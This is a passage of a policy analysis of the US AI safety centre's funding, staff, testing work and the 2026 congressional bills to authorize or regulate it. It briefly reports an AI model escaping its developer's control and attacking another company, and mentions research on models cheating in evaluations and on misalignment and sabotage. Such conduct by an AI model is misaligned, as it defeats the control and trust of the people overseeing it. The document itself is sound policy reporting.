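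For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST by more than half but raise the centre's budget to $27 million, a sign that it did not want the centre to wither. Much of the cut to NIST would have come from dropping one-off projects and closing a programme for small manufacturers, but quantum and biotechnology research would also have lost money. The centre's increase included about $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems, and another $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". The request would also have paid for 34 new AI posts.

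In January, neither Kratsios nor Obernolte gave a figure for what the centre needed. In the exchange about codifying it, Obernolte argued for doing so on the grounds of continuity. When asked about the wider plan, Kratsios said that AI was the only area where the administration had kept its proposed research funding steady.

At a budget hearing on 22 July, two days after the news of Fall's resignation, Kratsios said the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The people it wants can easily earn more at a company, so he hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty", a few years in government before they go back. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", ten times its budget and five times what his own bill then authorized. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company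 that hosts open AI models.

### Staff

NIST dismissed dozens of employees in March 2025, far fewer than the 500 that people had feared. More people left over the following months. In January 2026 Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told Kratsios that NIST had fired over 400 employees. Kratsios replied that he was not familiar with the particular firings, but he defended the general policy of reshaping agencies around their legal duties and the president's aims. If Subramanyam's figure is right, NIST lost roughly one in eight of the 3,400 people it had at the end of 2024.

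NIST's founding act did not protect these people, because it does not fix how many the agency must employ.

Neither man gave a figure for the centre. The Associated Press described it in November as "tiny" and said it had seen departures. But Longterm Wiki lists six technical teams in April 2026, including teams for cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The 34 posts in the 2027 request would enlarge the centre considerably, if Congress funds them and people apply.

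### Testing agreements and published work

The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* records. It then worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agreements were voluntary, but the companies did not let them lapse when the administration changed. Both said in September 2025 that they were still working with the centre, and OpenAI credited it with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user.

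The centre has also announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and an arrangement with the General Services Administration to evaluate AI systems before federal agencies buy them. NIST's list of the centre's announcements is undated.

The institute's publications changed more than its agreements did. Before 2025 it published joint tests of unreleased models and draft guidelines on preventing misuse. Since then, most of the models named in its published evaluations have been Chinese. It assessed several DeepSeek models in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Obernolte praised the first DeepSeek report in January as strong work on national security.

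These reports show that the centre still has people who can test a capable model. They give little evidence about its access to unreleased models, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Z.ai models are open-weight. Anyone can download and run them, so the centre did not need a company's permission to test them.

The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its safety reports on certain systems had suddenly ceased. The centre published an assessment of a Z.ai model that came out in mid-August, and under its newest name it has issued a paper on handling incidents during training and testing. It has also released a draft on measuring "uplift" (how much a model helps someone do a task they could not otherwise do), which is open for comment until February 2027, and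 papers on the statistics of evaluations and on how models cheat in them. The complaint is more convincing if it concerns results on American frontier models, which matter most for judging whether the centre can report an unwelcome finding.

In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*. There are good reasons to keep some of this private, since a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is partly a guide to making one. But when both the test and the result are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre found nothing, found a problem and fixed it with the company, or was told to keep quiet.

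The centre gained no power over companies in this period. Any pressure on them comes from the White House. In September, Trump asked the leading companies to accept a voluntary safety pact with "tremendous self-policing". The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If those auditors end up doing most of the testing, the government's own testers may have less to do.

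### Gutted, or useful enough to keep

People disagreed about what the institute's change of name meant almost as soon as it happened. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, called it a shift from a vision of governance centred on long-term risks and public accountability to one centred on speed and global competition. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* also attributed the change to the administration's move away from AI safety. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described it as the continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had lobbied for the 2024 bills and wanted the institute to survive, so it had good reason to describe the change that way. But Obernolte,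 who was under no such pressure in January 2026, also thought that the two bodies did many of the same things.

The institute lost leaders and an unknown number of staff, which were serious losses for a small body, but it could still do technical work in the autumn of 2026. It kept its budget, its home in NIST and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it went on testing models. The administration also tried to more than double its funding. The claim that the administration gutted the institute therefore does not fit the evidence very well.

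Carvao's charge that the government turned the institute to other purposes is about half right. The centre's tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers are close to what the institute was set up to do, and to what the testbeds in the Senate bill were meant to do. But the centre lost the wider idea of safety and some of its independence in choosing what to study. Its best-known work since 2025 is unlikely to displease the White House, because the focus on Chinese models suits an administration that sees AI as a race with China. That does not make the results wrong, and a government has good reasons to want to know what a rival's models can do.

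The events of 2025 fit the view that the institute survived by being useful. Lutnick could easily have closed it, but he kept it under a new name and with a different emphasis, and the Action Plan gave it work. No public record shows how he reached the decision, so his motive is inferred from what the administration did next. Support from companies probably helped. OpenAI was still asking policymakers in the summer of 2026 to give the centre more money and backing.

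In 2026, the centre became more useful as models became more dangerous, but this did not make it more secure. It lost two directors in about three months and got no permanent replacement, and the White House took a closer interest in its work. An institute that exists because officials find it useful has little protection when those officials want a different director or would rather not publish a result.

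A statute like the 2024 bills would have prevented few of these things. It would have blocked both name changes, or at least sent them to Congress. It would not have kept Burns in his job, made the centre publish its results, or stopped its staff from taking informal direction from the White House while the director of NIST was formally in charge.

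## The US authorization bills of 2026

Between February and June 2026, members of Congress introduced three bills that would establish the US institute in law but leave companies free to refuse its tests. Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced their Senate bill. Ted Lieu included a lightly revised version of the 2024 House text in a much larger bill. Jay Obernolte wrote a stronger bill, H.R. 9363, which a House committee approved unanimously even though its sponsor and the committee's chair thought it offered too little money. None had become law by early December.

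### The Senate bill under a new name

Senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act as S. 3952 on 26 February 2026, almost fourteen months after its predecessor lapsed. The same four senators led it, but Young's name now came first and his party held the majority.

The two lead sponsors' press releases were plainly written for different readers. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the new version of the bill reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre. Cantwell's release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global*, does not mention the rebranding and mentions the Action Plan only in a quoted outside endorsement. Cantwell's release also adds civil society to the list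 of partners and still has a heading about authorizing "the NIST AI Safety Institute".

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) uses the name that Howard Lutnick chose in 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's mission, to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, is the same as in the version that Cantwell's committee approved in 2024. The word "safety", which was in the institute's earlier name, does not appear in the section that creates the centre.

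The centre would have 17 duties, several of which follow the Action Plan closely. It would have to meet agencies and companies twice a year to discuss how to build evaluations, and produce resources so that agencies could run their own. It would also develop best practices on the quality of scientific data for training models. Other duties have little to do with testing AI, such as keeping a list of occupations that need more training, studying weaknesses in the supply of computer chips, and looking into how the government could use AI against fraud.

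Somebody in government should probably do these things, but the bill authorizes no money for the centre, so every extra duty would compete with testing for the time of a very small staff. The bill still uses mild language about the dangers that the institute was set up to study. The centre would "examine" safeguards against cyberattacks and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most of the hands-on testing would again happen in the separate testbed programme.

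Of the committee's 2024 additions, the sponsors dropped Young's foundation for raising private donations and Ted Cruz's directive forbidding agencies to promote certain concepts. The directive had less purpose once the Action Plan had directed NIST to remove diversity from its guidance. The sponsors kept Cruz's audits of outside workers and Ted Budd's conditions on Chinese participation in standards coalitions.

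The drafters also overlooked a few things, including a clause on public datasets that still refers to Department of Energy programmes set up "in accordance with Executive Order 14110", the Biden order that Trump had revoked more than a year before.

### The price of Republican support in the Senate

By 2026, Republican support seems to have required dropping the institute's name and its association with Biden. The sponsors replaced the name and borrowed duties from Trump's plan, but did not change the mission. They had made a larger concession in 2024, when their own replacement text removed the institute's duty to carry out regular capability evaluations. They did not try to restore that duty in 2026.

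It is unclear what the new changes achieved. Republicans Young and Marsha Blackburn, and later Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds, had sponsored the bill when it still used the word "safety". The Republican the sponsors most needed to persuade was Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee and could decide whether to hold a markup. Removing the old name addressed one of his complaints, that the bill codified a "radical" institute. But the bill does not appear to have advanced since its introduction, so either that change was not enough for Cruz or he had other priorities.

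Outside Congress, much the same broad coalition supported the bill as before. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Business Software Alliance endorsed it, and so did Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, which want stricter rules. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the centre the government's "core in-house capacity for measuring and evaluating frontier AI systems". That is a fair description of the centre's work, but it somewhat overstates what the bill would require.

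The Software & Information Industry Association, another trade group, said in its endorsement that the UK institute had ten times the staff and funding. The bill would do little to close this gap, though it would again double the number of technical experts NIST as a whole could hire outside the normal process.

### The 2024 House text in a larger bill

Lieu, a lead sponsor of the House bill in 2024, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in April as H.R. 8516. Its six titles cover subjects from deepfakes and whistleblowers to AI lessons in schools. The first section would establish the centre, and most of it comes from the 2024 bill with new dates.

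Lieu adopted the administration's name for the centre but kept safety among its purposes, along with reliability, robustness, resilience and security. The bill would also require NIST to support research on safety risks "across several timescales", which could include dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. Staff and outsiders could still confidentially report breaches of scientific integrity.

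The bill repeats the weaknesses of 2024, because the centre would depend on Congress for money and its evaluations would be voluntary. The director of NIST, or someone the director chose, would run the centre. Three months later, Arvind Raman took charge of both NIST and the centre, which is roughly the arrangement the bill describes. The bill authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2027, the same amount the centre already gets, and nothing after that.

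The House Science Committee did not take up Lieu's bill at its June markup. It chose Obernolte's text for the centre, and approved separate bills on several other subjects in Lieu's bill, including AI education, computing resources for researchers and a database of AI flaws.

### What H.R. 9363 would set up

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9363, on 18 June. The original co-sponsors included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chaired the Science Committee. A week later the committee replaced the bill's text with a revised version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which is the one described below.

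The bill would name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security" and keeping the initials CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days to establish it inside NIST, whether or not Congress had provided money. The center would measure the risks of AI systems, especially to national and economic security, and help companies and agencies exchange information about them. It would also support American leadership in developing and evaluating AI.

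More specific duties fall on the centre's director, who would have to:

- evaluate and improve defences against seven listed threats, among them prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and model extraction (copying a model by questioning it);
- set up a process for developers to sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
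- evaluate advanced systems from both American developers and those in adversary countries;
- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them;
- compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems over time.

The most important difference between H.R. 9363 and the bills the two committees approved in 2024 is its duty to evaluate, which is firmer than anything in either of them. Under the new bill, a director who gave up testing to concentrate on standards would be breaking the law. A company could still refuse to hand over an unreleased model, because the bill gives the director no regulatory or enforcement powers.

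Most of these duties resemble the mission statement the centre has had since 2025, so the bill would write into law the role that the Trump administration gave the institute. It leaves out the task of defending American companies against foreign regulation and instead lets the centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. This would cover the centre's existing cooperation with the British.

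The table compares the three bills, with H.R. 9363 as in the substitute.

| | S. 3952 (Young and Cantwell) | H.R. 8516 (Lieu) | H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Duty to establish it | Within 90 days | If Congress provides money | Within 60 days |
| Evaluating models | Assess systems from public or volunteered information | Optional | Required, with access by agreement |
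| Director | No separate post | Director of NIST or a designee | Appointed within three months |
| Experts outside normal hiring | 30 for all of NIST | Extends NIST's existing authority by two years | 15 for the centre |
| Money authorized for the centre | None | $10 million, fiscal 2027 only | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Expiry | None for the centre | After six years | After five years |

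The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This is much better than the Senate bill, under which only the centre and the company could see confidential material, because an alarming test result could reach the people responsible for national security. But no federal, state, local or tribal government could use information from a company to regulate the activity that information concerned.

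The post would have little protection. The Commerce Department would appoint someone with suitable experience, without a Senate vote or a fixed term, and could presumably remove that person just as easily. Collin Burns could have lost the job in the same way under this bill.

The bill also would not require the centre to publish its findings. The director "may" publish an evaluation, but could not release information from a company without that company's consent. Most of the models named in the centre's published evaluations are already Chinese, and the bill could reinforce this pattern because the centre needs no such consent for a Chinese model that anyone can download. The bill omits the confidential channel for reporting breaches of scientific integrity. Publications would instead go through NIST's normal internal review, as far as the director found that practicable.

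The director would also have to define, within 180 days, which systems the main evaluation duties cover. The definition must identify systems with implications for national or economic security. Unlike Biden's order, the bill sets no threshold of computing power, which should make it easier to keep the definition current as the technology changes. But the director would have to coordinate the definition with the president's science adviser, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. A White House that wanted the centre to do less could therefore press for a narrow definition.

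The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce study whether to move the centre from NIST to another part of the department or make it an agency of its own, and what further powers and money it should have. The study is optional, but if the secretary carried it out, Congress would have to receive it within 30 days.

### What changed before the vote

The substitute differs from the draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* of 16 June by more than the "conforming and technical changes" described in the House Science Committee's record, *Full Committee Markup*. It replaces the draft's term "covered frontier systems" with "covered artificial intelligence systems". The draft let NIST write the definition alone. It also required the director to publish standards and guidelines after consulting AI developers. The substitute drops the duty to publish and tells the director to seek the views of small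 businesses, academics and non-profits.

The substitute also removes some of the draft's assurances against regulation. The draft said that nothing in it would give regulatory authority to any agency at any level of government, but the substitute withholds that authority only from the centre's director. This has little practical effect, since the bill gives those agencies no new powers.

The bill contains some drafting errors. It gives the title of the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology as "Standards and Innovation", and its entry for the table of contents still uses the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the body. These errors are easy to fix, but they suggest that the committee was working quickly.

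The committee marked up the bill on 25 June. Zoe Lofgren, still the committee's senior Democrat, had complained in 2024 about dropping the institute's name. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) called the bill "critical legislation" and did not object to the new name.

Members adopted three Democratic amendments by voice vote. Bill Foster, who had dismissed the 2024 effort as "just noise" without more money, added the testing of AI agents to the standards work. Foushee's amendment added research on explaining how models reach their outputs. George Whitesides of California extended the voluntary evaluations, where practicable, to autonomous AI research and development, meaning AI systems' ability to do AI research without people. AI that can improve its successors is a main concern of researchers who study loss of control.

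Foushee withdrew another amendment, summarised in the committee's record as adding child safety assessments. The amendment would also have added "model misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and "model sabotage" to the director's list of threats. The threats that remain on the list mostly concern what people do to models rather than what a model might do by itself. The director could still study misalignment under the bill's general clauses, but would not have to. About four weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and attacked another company.

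The day after the markup, Foushee's office issued a press release titled *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), but neither the substitute nor any of the three adopted amendments contains the word "safety". This omission shows better than the Senate bill does what Republican support required in 2026. House Republicans were willing to back a body with firmer testing duties and twice the money that the 2024 bills had offered. In return, the text defined the body's work in terms of security and foreign adversaries, and Democrats could add work on dangerous capabilities as long as it fit that description.

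The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none.

### Twenty million or a hundred million

Obernolte proposed two amendments and withdrew both. One would have raised the authorization from $20 million a year to $100 million. The other would have removed the limit of 15 on "critical technical experts", whom the Secretary of Commerce could hire outside the normal rules and pay up to the vice president's salary.

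Congress had allowed the centre up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. If Congress appropriated the full amount, the bill would double that to $20 million a year. Obernolte's amendment would have multiplied it by ten. Over fiscal years 2027 to 2032, the bill authorizes $120 million and the amendment would have authorized $600 million, compared with $60 million at the 2026 level. The $20 million does not rise with prices, so with inflation at 3% a year the last instalment would be worth about $17 million in 2027 money.

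Trump's budget had asked for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, $7 million more than the bill would authorize. Because House rules treat an authorization as a ceiling, a bill meant to strengthen the centre could have given opponents a reason to resist the president's own request. NIST's general authority over AI research might cover the difference, but supporters would have been better off not having to make that argument.

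The Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at eight times that of the American centre, and the Software & Information Industry Association puts it at ten times. On those estimates, $20 million would bring the centre to between a fifth and a quarter of the British level, while the $100 million in the amendment would have matched or slightly exceeded it.

Hardly anyone at the markup defended the lower figure. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called it "insufficient" for the duties in the bill. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said he fully supported the increase and that funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". This reversed the position of the committee's Republican chair in 2024, who had thought $10 million more than enough.

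Obernolte said he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, and the answer would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor. That is true, but it does not justify keeping a figure that everybody thinks is wrong. Babin came closer to the real difficulty when he said that the committee should authorize the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". The amendment would probably have passed in committee, since the chair and the sponsor both supported it. The resistance they feared must have been outside the committee, most likely among Republicans in the full House or the Senate who dislike new spending, though neither man named anyone.

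The limit on experts raises a similar problem. Fifteen places of its own would help the centre more than a share of NIST's 15. But the clause says that the secretary may appoint no more than 15 people "under this subsection", which also contains the power to appoint ordinary staff. Read literally, this would cap the centre's new appointments of every kind at 15, fewer than half of the 34 new AI posts in the administration's budget request. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, but the wording is still worth correcting because a future secretary who wanted a small centre could rely on it.

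Even on the normal reading, the two amendments complemented each other, because a centre with $100 million a year and only 15 places at competitive pay would have had trouble spending the money on the people it most needed. Obernolte acknowledged that he did not know the right number of experts either.

### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9363 has advanced the furthest of the three bills. In November, the American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors and showed no action after the committee's vote. The other two bills do not appear to have had a markup.

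All three bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. With a month left, they can realistically become law only as part of a larger bill that Congress has to pass, a route that failed in December 2024. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bills will have new numbers and the committee's 29 votes will have no procedural effect. Those votes may still help politically, as a record that Republicans and Democrats agreed on a text.

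Anyone who revives the bills will also have to decide what to call the centre. Two of them use the name it had until September 2026, and H.R. 9363 uses a name it has never had. Enacting any of them would replace the name that Trump gave the centre in his order on "super intelligence", and the bill would go to him for signature. Congress could avoid that dispute by changing a few words, but a later president may dislike the name it writes into law just as much.

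H.R. 9363 would give the centre only a temporary basis in statute. If Trump signed it before the end of this Congress, the section would expire around the end of 2031, about three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. After that, the centre could continue only at the discretion of whoever runs the Commerce Department, as it does now.

Besides this bill, Obernolte was working on the draft Great American AI Act, which would authorize the $100 million a year that he had asked his committee for, according to Axios. The draft would tie the money to much more contentious provisions, including new duties for AI companies and the preemption of state laws.

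## The US bills of 2026 that tie the institute to regulation

The draft Great American AI Act would have had the centre oversee new legal duties on AI companies. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it at the start of June 2026, about two weeks before Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363. They never introduced the draft, and in July they replaced it with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. By early December members had put forward three tougher proposals: Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a regulator in the Commerce Department could help keep a dangerous model off the market. Neither chamber had voted on any of them.

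### The centre in the June draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and much of it concerns workforce training, cybersecurity and research. Section 102 gives the Commerce secretary 60 days to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and another three months to appoint a director, with no Senate vote and no fixed term. The section does not require the secretary to keep the centre inside NIST.

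The director would have had 27 duties. Many match those in Young and Cantwell's Senate bill, down to the list of occupations that need more training. The director would also have had to evaluate American and foreign AI systems. The most important addition was licensing "independent verification organizations", private firms that would audit AI developers.

The audits would have applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping control. Every six months a licensed auditor would check whether the plan was good enough and whether the company was following it.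 The company would have to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems. The auditor would report to the centre's director, who could order extra audits and refer violations to the Attorney General. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to the centre within 15 days.

Under the draft, the director could not stop a company from releasing a model, and the centre's own testers had no right to see one. The auditors got compulsory access, and the centre judged their methods. Before licensing an auditor, the director had to find that its methods would ensure "acceptable" risk, defined as risk outweighed by a model's expected benefits. No one can reliably measure either the risks or the expected benefits of a frontier model, so the centre would have needed good testers just to tell a competent auditor from a bad one.

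The draft authorized a generous $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, although the sum also had to cover the new regulatory work. The director could also charge auditors and large developers fees, up to the cost of the centre's work, and spend the proceeds without an appropriation, which none of the authorization bills allows. Appropriators who disliked the centre could have withheld the $100 million, but they would have found it harder to cut off the fees. The draft also let the secretary hire any number of technical experts at up to the vice president's salary, while H.R. 9363 limits the number to 15.

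The section creating the centre and the section on companies' plans and incident reports would both have expired three years after enactment. The first audits were not due until the end of the first year, so companies would have been subject to audits for about two years.

### The dispute over preemption

In exchange, the draft offered the industry federal preemption of state laws. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, Roll Call reported.

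Supporters of preemption argue that developers should face one set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the draft, later praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards in place of a patchwork of state ones, in a press release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. The draft still let state attorneys general request the audit reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that this kept the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

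The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, DLA Piper noted. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had endorsed the Senate's authorization bill, welcomed the draft's bipartisan support but opposed preemption, according to a news story on ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws.

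The three-year bar on state laws about how companies develop models would have lasted about as long as the American and British institutes have existed. A state that saw a new danger in the first year could not have passed such a law until the fourth. The critics therefore had a good point, even though the draft's federal duties were stronger than anything Congress had seriously considered before.

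Parts of the industry disliked the draft for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data developers would have to share. It also described the clause codifying the centre but reported no objections to it.

### The July bill drops the centre

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It kept the audits, narrowed the preemption and added a power to stop models. It does not mention the centre, and would give nearly all the regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

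| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (as introduced in July) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The existing centre | A new under secretary |
| Who appoints its head | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Money authorized | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | None |
| Fees | From auditors and large developers, up to the cost of the centre's work | From large developers, for the cost of registering them |
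| Expert hiring | No limit on numbers; pay up to the vice president's | No provision |
| Government testing | Director must evaluate systems | Technical assessment before some emergency orders |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce secretary |
| State laws | Displaces laws on AI development for three years | Displaces new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
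| Expiry | Centre and reporting duties after three years | None |

The under secretary would have had 180 days to write rules on companies' safety plans, the licensing of auditors and several other matters. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that the bill establishes this official in "a single line in the Definitions section". Unlike the other under secretaries of commerce, this one would not need Senate confirmation. The essay predicted an "unprepared, underpowered office" and argued that starting from nothing would make the deadline even harder to meet. These concerns seem justified because, of the five things a statute can fix, the July bill covers powers over companies in detail but contains almost nothing about money or staff.

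The emergency power would let the secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals. A company that disobeyed could have to pay $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. The bill sets no delay on this power, so it would take effect on enactment, while companies would have a year to publish their safety plans. The largest developers would not need an auditor's assessment until a year after the under secretary had licensed an auditor with the capacity to take them on.

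These orders would also be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe, so the White House could no longer get the same result by informally pressuring a company. To defend an order at a hearing, the secretary would have to show that the evidence supported it. Auditors would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. The centre's staff are the obvious people to check the auditors' findings, but the bill doesn't give them that role.

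The essay described the omission as part of a pattern of sidelining the centre, which had just lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. A more charitable explanation is that Obernolte had by then moved the centre into H.R. 9363, which the Science Committee had approved four weeks earlier. If Congress passed both bills, the government would have a testing centre in NIST and a separate regulator elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

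This division has precedents. In the last Congress, a Senate bill proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Congress, S. 5616). In 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing before release, housed in the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

The two House bills work poorly together, however, because H.R. 9363 bans regulating a company with the information it gives the centre. Suppose the centre tested a model under a voluntary agreement and found that it could help someone release a pathogen. The company's lawyers would argue that the Commerce secretary could not use that result in an emergency order. They might well win, and the secretary would then have to establish the model's danger another way.

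Supporters said the July bill handled preemption better than the June version. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in endorsements collected by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. The July preemption covers far less than the June version, and states would keep their power over how people use AI. But it has no end date, so states would give up more on disclosure, audits and incident reports than under the June version.

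### The proposals on the table in December

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding, government-written safety standards, with states free to go further. In October, even Cantwell, whose bill leaves testing voluntary, set out six principles for governing frontier AI in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

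Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the regulator can demand.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Private verification organizations would still do the assessments.

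Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verification, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that the law should require every AI company to accept independent monitors.

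The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary could block a release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight, which would allow it to forbid fully automated AI research.

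Hashim and colleagues describe the regulator in all three proposals as new, but they name CAISI as the body that could limit growth in capabilities under the SAFE AI Act. This suggests that the SAFE AI Act would turn the existing centre into a regulator, or rebuild it as one under the same initials, while the other two proposals would put a different office in charge. The FRONTIER Act had already done so in July.

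The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, evaluators would probably not start work inside companies until late 2028.

### Whether the package helps or hurts the office

Many people who want to establish the centre in statute also want to regulate AI companies, so it is natural to try to do both in one act. A body with legal duties towards companies is harder to abandon. When the centre lost its directors in 2026, no company's legal position changed. Under the June draft, every large developer would have needed an auditor with a licence that only the centre's director could grant, so companies would have demanded that somebody fill the post if it stayed empty.

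Giving the institute regulatory duties also makes it easier to ask for money. Obernolte asked for $100 million a year in the June draft but only $20 million in H.R. 9363. The larger figure is easier to justify for a body that licenses auditors and receives incident reports than for one that companies may ignore, although a figure in a discussion draft is not binding.

Sponsors also hope that a small office will get through Congress more easily as part of a large package. That worked for NIST's section on AI, but the package was the annual defence act, which Congress has to pass. Congress does not have to pass a 269-page AI bill, and each part of the bill adds opponents.

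As sceptics of legislative packages would have predicted, objections to preemption and auditing defeated the June draft's provision to put the centre into law. When the sponsors returned in July, they had revised the preemption and auditing provisions and removed the one on the centre, which nobody had opposed.

Separating the centre from the dispute over preemption has not got it into law either. H.R. 9363, which contains no preemption and puts no duties on companies, has not advanced beyond committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The preemption dispute may have indirectly held up the smaller bills, if House leaders preferred to settle AI policy all at once, but no published account shows this. A shortage of floor time would explain the delay just as well. H.R. 9363 does, however,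 have a record of unanimous support, which the package never had.

The FRONTIER Act has made no more visible progress. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* showed the July version still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Republican support shrank as preemption did. Three Republicans backed the June draft and the July bill, which both contained it. Of the December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and only one. The December proposals would also require more of companies, which may explain some of the lost support, but preemption seems to have been a large part of what Republicans were getting from the deal. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so proposals without preemption will have a better chance of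 reaching the floor, though Trump could still veto them.

### Testing companies while regulating them

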